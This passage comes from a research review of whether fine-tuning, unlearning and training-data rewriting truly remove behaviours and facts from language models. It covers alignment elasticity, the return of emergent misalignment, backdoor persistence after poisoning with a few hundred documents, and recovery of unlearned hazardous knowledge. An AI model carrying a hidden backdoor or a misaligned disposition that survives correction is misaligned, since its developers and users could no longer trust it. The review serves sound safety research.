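where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, adding new data should change the fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

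The theorem's assumptions limit what it shows about real models. It describes one model that compresses all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of texts in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

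The derivation also has problems. The paper defines $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so an increase in $\gamma$ should mean a better fit, but the researchers interpret it as a worse one. The proof also drops a term of order $1/k^2$ in the calculation for the larger dataset, although the result is of the same order. The case for elasticity therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

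Researchers tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier state than forwards to a later one. They fine-tuned a model in three stages, saved it after each, and collected answers from the saved versions. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The loss was lower when training went backwards in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although the gap was sometimes as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how varied the answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model returns to its earlier state more easily.

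In the other experiments, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first stage showed more of the trained behavior at first, but lost it faster and ended with less of it. The higher starting point left more room to fall, which could explain the faster drop but not the lower finish. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

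The effect also appeared in the opposite direction. When models were fine-tuned on negative reviews first, positive ones quickly reversed the change. Elasticity would therefore help a developer remove a fault added by fine-tuning, since both pretraining and earlier safety training work against the fault. It would make a disposition learned in pretraining harder to suppress, because the small suppression set would have less influence than the pretraining data.

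Backdoors fit the theory less well. A handful of poisoned examples is much smaller than any alignment dataset, yet the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments weakened only slowly during training on text without the trigger. The theorem does not account for whether the new data involve the same inputs as the old. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that drift comes mainly from those where an aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets.

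### Faster relearning at the same score

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated part of this work with newer models and proposed a different mechanism. They track the probability $s$ that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their equation, which leaves out similarities between examples, a training step changes $s$ in proportion to

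$$s(1-s)\,\big[\,-s\,C_{+} + (1-s)\,C_{-} + D\,\big]$$

Here $C_+$ measures how concentrated the model's aligned answers are on a few next tokens, and $C_-$ measures the same for its other answers. Each is a sum of squared probabilities. $D$ is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers, and negative if they resemble them less. The $C$ terms are a rebound force that depends only on the model's present state, while $D$ is the effect of the training data.

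Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned, all of these begin with the same word, and the rest are spread evenly over ten opening words. Then $C_+$ is 1, $C_-$ is 0.1, and the rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If the aligned answers were also spread evenly over ten words, the force would be only −0.08. Alignment taught with repetitive examples should therefore be easier to undo.

In the experiments, a model taught safety with a fixed refusal template lost its safety faster during later training than one taught with varied refusals, even when the later data were general instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers could not measure the two forces in real models, and they present the results only as consistent with the equation.

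They also confirmed that unsafe data quickly undid safety training and that harmless data quickly undid emergent misalignment. But the models returned rapidly to their starting level regardless of how long the first stage of training lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues found that models returned faster after more initial training.

In the most informative test, Huang and colleagues trained a behavior into a model, trained it out, and then trained the model on the original data again. They began the third stage from versions of the model whose scores were closest to the original model's. Models that had trained longer in the first stage learned the behavior faster in the third. This held for safety, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews.

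The models started the third stage with similar scores, so something the score did not measure must have caused the difference in how the behavior returned. A general pull toward the pretraining distribution can't explain this difference, because that pull would not depend on the length of the first stage. This result is better evidence of incomplete erasure than a rapid return alone. The main doubt is that models with a longer first stage may also have needed a different amount of training to bring their scores back down, so they could have differed in more than their exposure to the behavior.

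For emergent misalignment, this seems to conflict with the insecure-code results, in which repaired models became misaligned more slowly than the control. Both results can hold if the safety data used for suppression increased the models' resistance to becoming misaligned again by more than the remaining trace reduced it. Huang and colleagues matched the models' scores before retraining them, while He and colleagues compared models that differed in their safety training. Neither team tried to separate the two effects by training a misaligned model and an untouched one on the same safety data, matching their scores and then retraining both.

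### Return by another route

A behavior can also appear after long training because the model finds a new way to produce it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They compared a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same layer in a copy that had become misaligned through training on bad financial advice, and looked for features that had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned copy.

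They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice again, with a penalty for changing these features in the harmful direction. For features that become more active with misalignment, the training program minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary training loss, averaged like the penalty over the training text, $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero until a feature exceeds its original level, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For features that become less active with misalignment, the two activities swap places.

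After one pass through the financial data, 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned without the penalty. With a very strong penalty, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Across six subjects, a weaker penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and raised incoherence by less than three percentage points. The models still gave bad advice on the subject they were trained on, as intended.

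When training continued for several more passes, the misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. To check whether later layers had learned to work around the penalty, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, but the misalignment still returned. It disappeared when they replaced the penalized layer's activations with those of the original model while the answers were generated, so the cause lay in that layer or before it. They searched the same layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept the rate of misalignment consistently lower.

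Unlike the others, this was not a reactivation test, because the bad training data kept pushing the model toward misalignment. But it shows that a behavior's return does not prove that the original mechanism survived. It also shows that looking inside a model is a limited way to check for erasure, since the 20 known features could stay close to their original levels while the model gave harmful advice through other features.

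## Unlearning facts that the training data repeat often

Facts are easier to trace in training data than a disposition such as flattery. For example, a researcher with access to the data can count how often "China" and "Beijing" appear close together. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that facts with higher counts are harder to remove, at least with the methods they tried.

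### How repetition affects unlearning

Krishnan and colleagues first controlled how often facts appeared by training small models from scratch on invented biographies of 10,000 people. Each biography gave details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. One sixth of the people formed the high-count group. Each of them had ten times as many biographies in the training data as each of the others, with the same details in different wording. The models also trained on questions and answers for half of the people, which taught them the question format. After training, they correctly answered about 80% of the questions about the other half.

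The researchers then tried to remove one detail at a time, such as the employer, for either the high-count group or a low-count group of the same size. They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. Like gradient ascent, SimNPO makes the correct answers less likely, but its updates shrink as an answer becomes improbable. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". The researchers applied all three methods only to the questions, so the biographies could serve as a separate test. A model might no longer say where someone worked when asked, but still complete a sentence from that person's biography with the right company.

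In the smallest model, with 20 million weights, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both groups. The model could still complete many of the biographies, and its accuracy on them stayed about 20 percentage points higher for the high-count group. SimNPO showed the same trend. After refusal training, the models still completed the biographies with at least 98% accuracy in both groups. Refusal training had removed almost none of the facts, so it could not reveal an effect of frequency.

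The gap between the two tests widened in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies. Krishnan and colleagues take this as a sign that complete erasure is harder in larger models. The evidence is thin because the largest model had only 210 million weights, and the researchers used a lower learning rate for the two larger sizes than for the two smaller.

Their second experiment used OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. The researchers counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. They did this for questions about capital cities, questions about book authors, and a mixed set of questions from Wikipedia, and divided each set into three groups by count. They then made the model unlearn up to 100 facts from either the low-count or the high-count group, while training it normally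 on the middle group.

| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed Wikipedia questions | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

For the same loss of general ability, the model still answered more questions correctly about frequent facts than about rare ones. Even when its answers about frequent facts got worse, a probability-based test suggested that the model still retained them. The researchers showed the model a question with the correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". The score never dropped below 99% for frequent facts, but it fell further for rare ones. A developer who looked only at the generated answers would therefore have overestimated the forgetting, especially for the facts that the training data repeated most.

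The two kinds of test also gave different results for side effects. The model got worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, but its scores on multiple-choice tests, which depend only on the probabilities of the listed options, did not fall. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be damage to the model's general ability to answer questions.

The counts are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in the training data. *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* and William Shakespeare have a count of just 128, presumably because most texts call the play *Othello*. Famous facts also differ from obscure ones in ways other than frequency, since a model has learned far more about China than about Aruba. The results for invented biographies avoid that problem and support the same conclusion. The result is least clear for books. In their graph captions, the researchers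 claim an advantage for rare facts on only one of the two tests with gradient ascent and refusal training, and mention none with SimNPO.

Krishnan and colleagues show that facts repeated more often are harder to unlearn. The main limitation for estimating how many documents unlearning requires is that they did not vary the number of unlearning examples, so their results don't show how many more examples a fact would need if it were repeated ten times as often.

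### Varied wording and mixed passages

In the biographies, people in the high-count group had more descriptions, and their descriptions were also more varied. Variety alone seems to help unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models on facts about fictitious people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. One dataset had 862 facts about 100 people, and the researchers tried to remove 100 of the facts. The other had 20 questions about each of 200 authors, and they tried to remove everything about two of these people.

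They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors. The second method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the unwanted facts, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

A larger $\alpha$ removes more of the targeted facts but also does more damage to the retained ones. To measure this trade-off, Wu and colleagues plotted knowledge of the retained facts against knowledge of the targeted facts as unlearning became stronger, and calculated the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, and a higher value means the unlearning was more selective.

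Models trained on three paraphrases did at least as well as models trained on one description in 44 of 48 comparisons. But half of the comparisons used a measure that was not corrected for how well each model knew the facts at the start, and the models trained on paraphrases knew them better. All four exceptions came from the corrected measure, where the areas were fairly similar (0.52 to 0.69 with one description and 0.55 to 0.72 with three).

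This seems to contradict the finding that repetition makes unlearning harder. The results may differ because Krishnan and colleagues repeated only one group's biographies, whereas Wu and colleagues paraphrased every fact, including those they wanted to keep. Paraphrasing may have made the retained facts harder to remove too, which would make the unlearning more selective even if the targeted facts were no easier to remove. Neither team tested this.

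The wording of the surrounding passage had a clearer effect. When the training data presented all the facts about a person in one flowing biography, and the researchers tried to remove only some of them, the area fell to between 0.45 and 0.61 on the 862-fact dataset. The models often lost the facts they were meant to keep as fast as the ones being removed. Removing everything about 12 people, instead of scattered facts about many, raised the area by 0.02 to 0.13 in every setting. Giving each fact its own sentence within the biography raised it by 0.09 to 0.14.

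Ordinary web pages rarely separate their facts so neatly, which suggests that facts learned in pretraining are hard to remove one at a time. Wu and colleagues could not check this because they worked only with facts they had added by fine-tuning.

### Diffuse pathways inside the model

Some facts are hard to unlearn even when the training data present them all in the same way. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) investigated why by studying a model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on information about fictitious authors. For each of 400 questions, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components influenced the answer. The connections that matter for an answer form its circuit.

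They then ran an unlearning method several times to find a few questions whose answers consistently disappeared and a few whose answers consistently survived. These gave them an "easy" and a "hard" reference circuit. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the similarities of a question's circuit to the two references, its difficulty score is

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

A question with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A score of 0 means its circuit is the same as the easy one.

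Cheng and colleagues used the score to assemble easier and harder sets of facts, and applied the same unlearning methods to each. They based their measure of success on how little the model's answers overlap with the original ones. The average over the four methods with listed results was 57.8 for the usual set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. Unlearning the hard set also did slightly more damage to other knowledge.

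The circuits of easy facts relied heavily on a few shared connections, mostly in the model's early and middle layers. The circuits of hard facts used a wider range of connections, more of them close to the output. One early connection appeared in about 47% of easy circuits and 23% of hard ones. Cheng and colleagues reason that disrupting a few important connections is enough to remove an easy fact, while removing a hard one takes coordinated changes in many places. They did not test this by disabling the connections, so the evidence is correlational.

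The score also depends partly on unlearning itself, because the researchers chose the reference questions by testing which ones resisted unlearning. It still carried over to other unlearning methods, and choosing the reference questions with a different method gave similar scores (correlation 0.76).

Repetition may spread a fact over more pathways, which would link this finding to the frequency result. It would also explain why OLMo could still recognize the correct capital of China after its answers to the question had deteriorated. Neither study tested this link, since Cheng and colleagues did not measure frequency and Krishnan and colleagues did not examine circuits.

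### Forgetting a fact without its neighbors

Unlearning has two competing requirements. The model must stop revealing a fact however someone asks for it, including through questions that require an inference, and it must keep everything else it knows, including closely related facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls failure on the first requirement under-forgetting and failure on the second over-forgetting.

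They test both on four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. For each topic, they choose 25 facts and write three kinds of question about each. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question mentions only "the disaster of January 1986" and asks how far into the flight it happened. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant gets the model to state it.

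The facts to be kept include the shuttle's first flight, other accidents, and other space missions. They also include the answers to questions that only resemble the forbidden ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters or how deep the Challenger Deep is.

The researchers first unlearned the Challenger facts in a small Llama model using only direct questions and a less detailed set of facts to keep. They then repeated the unlearning with direct and reverse questions and a more detailed set of facts to keep. The table shows the share of facts that the model still revealed.

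| Method | Narrow training, direct questions | Narrow training, any question | Fuller training, any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on facts to keep | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO, the method from which SimNPO derives | 16% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++, the researchers' own method | 0% | 4% | 0% |

RMU disrupts the model's activations in one layer when it processes the text to be forgotten. It seemed to have removed nearly all the facts when the model was asked about them directly, but the model revealed every one of them in response to some other question. After the narrow training, the methods also destroyed much of what the model knew about the shuttle itself. Its score on questions about the shuttle fell from 44% to 16% or less with every method, and to zero with several. The fuller data improved every method in the table except RMU,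 so the choice of examples mattered about as much as the algorithm.

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse questions about the facts to be removed, even when its answer already begins with the first words of the correct one, and to keep its original predictions on everything else. When the researchers removed all four topics one after another from the same Llama model, the share of those facts it still revealed fell from 95% to 3%. Its average score on the facts it was meant to keep fell from 53.2% to 51.6%, but its score on the most closely related ones fell further, from 44.0% to 38.7%.

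This took about 750 training questions for each topic, or 30 per fact, along with the examples of what to keep. By comparison, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a backdoor is a response to a trigger, while each topic here covers 25 separate facts. Peleg and colleagues also didn't look for the smallest number of questions that would work. Because the model learns to refuse, the 3% is evidence that the facts were thoroughly suppressed, but they may still be in the weights.

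### Bringing back some facts by retraining on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. It uses facts that are independent of each other, so knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. A developer makes the model unlearn all of them. An attacker then retrains the model on most of the facts and tests it on the others. If the model can recall those, the retraining can't have taught them, so they must still have been in the weights.

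The underlying definition comes from information theory. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning is complete if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the information is really gone, the unlearned weights would look no different had the year been 1949.

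Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material to keep, and training on incorrect answers. They tested these methods on dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and questions about hazardous knowledge. In each case they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They report the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on those 157 facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

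For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing raised this figure somewhat above the share of knowledge that returned. On the dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to seriously damage the model's other knowledge.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing would probably give a similar rate, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one fine-tuned dataset. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) also report in *Anatomy of Unlearning* that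 the stage of training matters. Unlearning facts directly from pretrained models was unstable and prone to relearning, but it went more smoothly if they first fine-tuned the model on those facts.

The birthday experiment also gives the best evidence that the test works, because it was the only one where the researchers could compare their results with a model that had never learned the facts. For facts learned in pretraining, they had to rely on choosing questions that share little information. The test can also miss information if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest.

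No later method seems to have a published score on Deeb and Roger's exact test, which is demanding because it retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts. Peleg and colleagues ran two milder checks without that retraining. Later unlearning can sometimes undo earlier unlearning, but after JensUn++ had removed all four topics in turn, the Llama model still revealed none of the facts from the first three. JensUn++ also did better than the other methods after further training on the facts to keep. In a test on Korean, Lee and colleagues copied a model's outputs into a new model with random weights. This resisted relearning, but it requires training a new model, and their test did not use independent facts.

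### How far facts can stand in for dispositions

Models trained on ordinary data learn both facts and dispositions from many scattered documents, which also teach things the developer wants to keep. If repetition makes a fact harder to remove, a manner of speaking found in millions of documents would probably be hard to remove too. The mixed biographies suggest a further difficulty, since a model often learns flattery and politeness from the same sentence. If a model can stop answering a question but still complete the biography, it might also stop flattering in chat but still flatter when it drafts a letter.

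Dispositions may also be easier to change than facts. Correcting one fact doesn't correct an unrelated one, so a developer has to deal with each separately, but training a model on frank answers about poems might also make it franker about business plans. Changing a disposition might then take far fewer examples than the number of documents that taught it would suggest, especially if the model can already write frankly in other contexts. On the other hand, the developer can't solve the problem by training the model to refuse. A model can say that it doesn't know a date, but it has to answer in some manner when someone asks for its opinion of a poem, so the developer must supply a replacement for the flattery.

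Deeb and Roger's test depends on facts being independent, so it doesn't transfer to dispositions either. Retraining a model to flatter poets could teach it to flatter entrepreneurs, even if it had never flattered anyone before. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same problem for capabilities such as coding, which they can't divide into unrelated parts.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the paper, Roger (2024) is more hopeful about removing skills. He argues that writing Python requires knowledge of its syntax, which a developer could remove like any other fact. It is hard to say what knowledge flattery requires. Roger also accepts that removing information cannot stop a model from working it out again. This is not a concern for a random birthday, which a model has no way to infer, but a model could easily infer that people enjoy praise from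 everything else it knows about them.

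## Rewriting the evidence for a rule and retraining

Instead of using unlearning, a developer could change the training text and train a new model. Li and Sreedhar (2026) did this in *Natural Ungrokking* with the evidence for two rules of English grammar. A model learns such a rule, like a disposition, from a very large number of ordinary sentences. But a program can find most of those sentences, so the researchers could rewrite any share of them and measure the effect.

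### A pronoun rule and a competing default

The pronoun should match the gender of the name, so "she" should follow "Sue cried because". A model can also default to "he" after any name, because "he" is more common overall in web text. The test compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" after girls' names, where this rule and the default lead to different pronouns. Prompts with boys' names, such as "Tom cried because", serve as a control because both lead to "he".

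The models had 11.5 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Some trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and others on filtered web text. The rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs. In one web run, the model answered 94% of the prompts with girls' names correctly by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500, although its training text had not changed.

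The paper's title comes from "grokking", a model's sudden shift from memorizing its training examples to generalizing from them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) predicted "ungrokking", in which a model loses the ability to generalize after further training on too small a dataset. Li and Sreedhar call their case natural because the model loses this ability within a single training run on unaltered text.

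They track the competition with a margin, averaged over a set $P$ of prompts with girls' names:

$$\text{CM} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\big[\log p(\textit{she} \mid x) - \log p(\textit{he} \mid x)\big]$$

A positive margin means the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he". In the main TinyStories runs, the margin ended at 3.68, so "she" was about 40 times as probable as "he" on a typical prompt. In the matching web runs, it ended at −0.52, so "he" was about 1.7 times as probable as "she". In the two web runs where the researchers considered the margin reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the fall in accuracy.

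They argue that web text reinforces "he" more often than it reinforces the link between a girl's name and "she", so the default grows stronger until it displaces the rule. They add that the models still handled the prompts with boys' names, and so had not lost the sentence pattern as a whole. This is weak evidence, because a model that always wrote "he" would also get those prompts right. A program that only counted pairs of neighboring words in the web text did this, scoring 100% on boys' names and 0% on girls'.

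A simple classifier was used to tell girls' names from boys' names based on the models' activations at the point where they predict the pronoun. It was right 96% of the time for the TinyStories models but only 56% for the web models. Guessing would give 50%. The web models therefore don't seem to encode the name's gender at that point and then override it. However, the classifier did little better on the web models while they still followed the rule (50% to 64%), so it probably misses some of the information they use.

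### How much of the evidence had to change

To test the effect of the evidence itself, Li and Sreedhar returned to TinyStories and changed "she" to "he" after girls' names, leaving the rest of the text alone. The stories contain a supporting case about every 600 tokens, or roughly 480,000 over a training run. Each change removes one supporting case and adds a piece of competing evidence, meaning text that teaches a different response to the same input. If there are $S$ supporting and $C$ competing cases, changing a share $p$ of the supporting ones gives a ratio of

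$$\frac{(1-p)\,S}{C + p\,S}$$

The original ratio was 7.9. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives $p = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - C/S)$, or about 43.7%. Reaching the same ratio by deleting supporting cases without replacing them would require deleting 87% of them.

| Share of "she" changed to "he" | Support to competing evidence | Runs where the rule survived | Runs where the rule was lost | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
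| 0% | 7.91 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | +3.68 |
| 43.7% | 1.04 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | +0.27 |
| 64.5% (voided) | 0.49 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −0.38 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −2.99 |

A rule counted as surviving if accuracy ended at 80% or more and the control held, and as lost if accuracy had once reached 80% but ended at 60% or less. Changing 43.7% of the cases weakened the rule but did not eliminate it by this standard. Two of the three runs met neither definition, and "she" went from 40 times as probable as "he" to 1.3 times as probable.

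Even the complete rewrite had a limited effect. After one of those three runs, the model still chose "she" on half of the test prompts. The edit had left reflexive pronouns such as "herself" unchanged, and all three models still matched these to the name's gender as accurately as before, even though they had learned to write "he" after girls' names.

The second rule is to use "an" before a vowel sound. TinyStories contains 485,862 supporting cases and 20,731 competing ones. The researchers changed "an" to "a" in five different shares of the supporting cases.

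| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Approximate number of changes | Support to competing evidence | Mean final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 243,000 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 324,000 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 364,000 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 437,000 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 486,000 | 0 | 0.00 |

Li and Sreedhar had to rewrite nine-tenths of the evidence to lower accuracy to 13%. Making 250 changes would lower the ratio only from 23.4 to about 23.1. They did not test so few changes, but nothing in their results suggests that 250 would noticeably weaken the rule.

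The figures in the middle of this table are imprecise. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended as far apart as 13% and 47% at the same dose. In 10 of the 12 runs at the four intermediate doses, accuracy was still changing substantially when training stopped, so longer training might have given different figures. The steady fall in the averages is more reliable than any single average.

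The experiment also can't show whether the number of competing cases matters apart from the ratio, because the amount of text stayed the same. An earlier study suggests that both matter. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained several copies of the model BERT from scratch and tested whether they made verbs agree with their subjects. The models' predictions depended on how often a verb form appeared in training, both in total and relative to the alternative form.

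### Adding support back

Li and Sreedhar found the reverse of easy installation and difficult removal. They could destroy the pronoun rule by editing the evidence for it, but could not restore it by adding evidence. They replaced some of the neutral web text with an equal amount of new documents in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names, then trained new models. The rule did not return in any of the 12 runs, even at the largest of four doses, which supplied three times the density of supporting evidence found in TinyStories.

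The average margin rose to +0.16 with support at the TinyStories density but fell back to −0.28 at triple that density. One run at the TinyStories density answered 92% of the prompts with girls' names correctly, but the researchers excluded it because it failed the control with boys' names, a sign that the model had started writing "she" regardless of the name.

The paper's headline result is that the rule did not return even with 450 times the level of support that naturally sustains it. That figure compares ratios of supporting to competing cases, which were 3,565 to 1 for the names in the added documents and 7.9 to 1 for the tested names in TinyStories. The first ratio is so high mainly because the added documents contain hardly any competing cases. The density of support in those runs was no higher than in TinyStories.

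The added documents also used different names from the test, so that a model could not pass merely by memorizing the documents. The removal experiment had rewritten the evidence about the tested names, but the restoration experiment added evidence about other names and left the existing web text about the tested ones in place. The model therefore had to generalize from the new names and also overcome the old evidence, so the restoration did not simply reverse the removal, although the paper describes the two experiments as the same edit in opposite directions. A closer reversal would have changed "he" to "she" after the tested names in the web text, which Li and Sreedhar did not try.

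"Restoring" also describes most of these runs only loosely. Every model started from random weights, with the new documents spread through its training, so the runs mainly tested whether extra support could prevent the loss. About 36% of the documents arrived after step 2,800, when the rule had usually collapsed already. The researchers therefore ran two more versions with support at the TinyStories density, one with all the documents in the first 2,400 steps and the other with all of them in the last 1,600. Neither version produced a recovery in any of its three runs.

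The late version comes closest to restoring a rule that a model has lost, but a falling learning rate handicapped it for 1,320 of its 1,600 steps.

Li and Sreedhar suggest that a model settles early on which rules to keep, and that later training consolidates the choice. One of the early runs fits this poorly. Its accuracy reached 100% while the added documents were arriving, then fell to 66% after they stopped. This looks more like a competition that continues throughout training, although it is a single run.

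The researchers also looked for the asymmetry inside individual models by copying the output of one component at a time between a run's best checkpoint and its last. In the web runs without added documents, copying one component's output from the best checkpoint into the final model recovered at most 38% of the lost margin, while copying a single component's output in the other direction was enough to cause at least 52% of the loss. We would expect this if the rule depends on several components working together, since a fault in one can break the rule but repairing one cannot fix it. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew the main results and present it only as description.

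### Voided runs and failed predictions

Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions before seeing the relevant data. Of these, 22 were correct, 12 were wrong, and 8 were not scored because a control or a measurement had failed.

They voided the result for the 64.5% edit to the pronoun rule because two of its three models also got worse at choosing between "a" and "an", even though the edit had left the evidence for that choice unchanged. Counting the result would have strengthened their case, since all three models lost the pronoun rule. The complete rewrite changed more words and passed the same check, so ordinary variation between runs may have caused the problem with "a" and "an". They also ignored the margin in any run where it never reached 0.5. Only one of the three runs with early documents reached that threshold, so they could not compare the margins of the early and late versions.

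The researchers predicted that every web run would end with the default ahead, but one ended with the rule ahead and an accuracy of 77%, just below the standard for survival. They also predicted that rules with a higher ratio of support to competing evidence would do better on web text. This held in one of three settings, and the order was partly reversed in the other two. Their program for counting evidence missed many cases in the web text, so inaccurate counts may explain the failure. Either way, developers can't yet use the ratio to determine how much evidence to rewrite for a new rule.

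The main pronoun test has only 12 prompts held back for the final evaluation. A further set of 864 prompts, covering three kinds of rule in new sentence patterns, gave similar results. After the complete rewrite, accuracy on the pronoun prompts in this larger set was between 5% and 22%.

The more serious limit of this workshop paper is that its models are tiny. Li and Sreedhar found that the pronoun rule rose and fell in the same way in small public Pythia models, but this pattern had disappeared by 410 million weights. Larger models may therefore keep a rule when trained on a mixture of evidence that makes a tiny model lose it, and nobody has repeated the edits on models of that size. The results also cover only two rules, both grammatical.

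### Deleting the direct examples

Deleting the examples of a construction usually harms a model's learning of it far less than rewriting them does. In *filtered-corpus training*, researchers remove every sentence that contains a construction, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it has learned the construction anyway. *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) did this with 15 filters on Wikipedia text.

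One filter removed sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. The model could still learn that verbs agree with their subjects from simpler sentences, and that "of lights" describes a sketch from sentences where such phrases appear in the object. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy on the deleted constructions, on average across all the filters, but their accuracy on one construction involving "only" fell by about 29 points.

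Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, identified some of the text that fills the gap. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually introduces a plural. They removed all 2,448 examples they could detect in a collection of 100 million words. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 47%, still far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. To count as correct, the proper phrase had to score higher than four faulty versions.

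They then also removed related expressions, such as "a few days" and sentences that treat "five miles" as singular. This reduced the probability of the unseen phrases more than removing a large random sample of other text did. When they kept the original phrases in the training text, removing the related ones had much less effect. The model could therefore learn the construction from either source.

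Replacing the phrases with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days", lowered accuracy only slightly further, to about 43%. The test's faulty versions did not include this word order, so the scrambled phrases did not directly teach the model any of the wrong answers. This may explain why rewriting did not have the strong effect here that it had in *Natural Ungrokking*.

Li and Sreedhar consider their results consistent with these. They say indirect evidence can sustain a rule when the direct evidence is missing, but not when the direct evidence contradicts it. They note that the pronoun rule survived the 43.7% dose, which they describe as the closest to pure deletion. That dose is not very close, since it also turned more than 40% of the supporting cases into competing ones. Because none of their runs only deleted evidence, Li and Sreedhar can't show how much of the damage came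 from losing support and how much from adding contradictions.

Indirect evidence does have limits. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, note that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalization from it. Their own experiment searched for it without guessing in advance which sentences would matter. They estimated how the loss on a grammar test, $f$, would change if training had left out sentence $i$:

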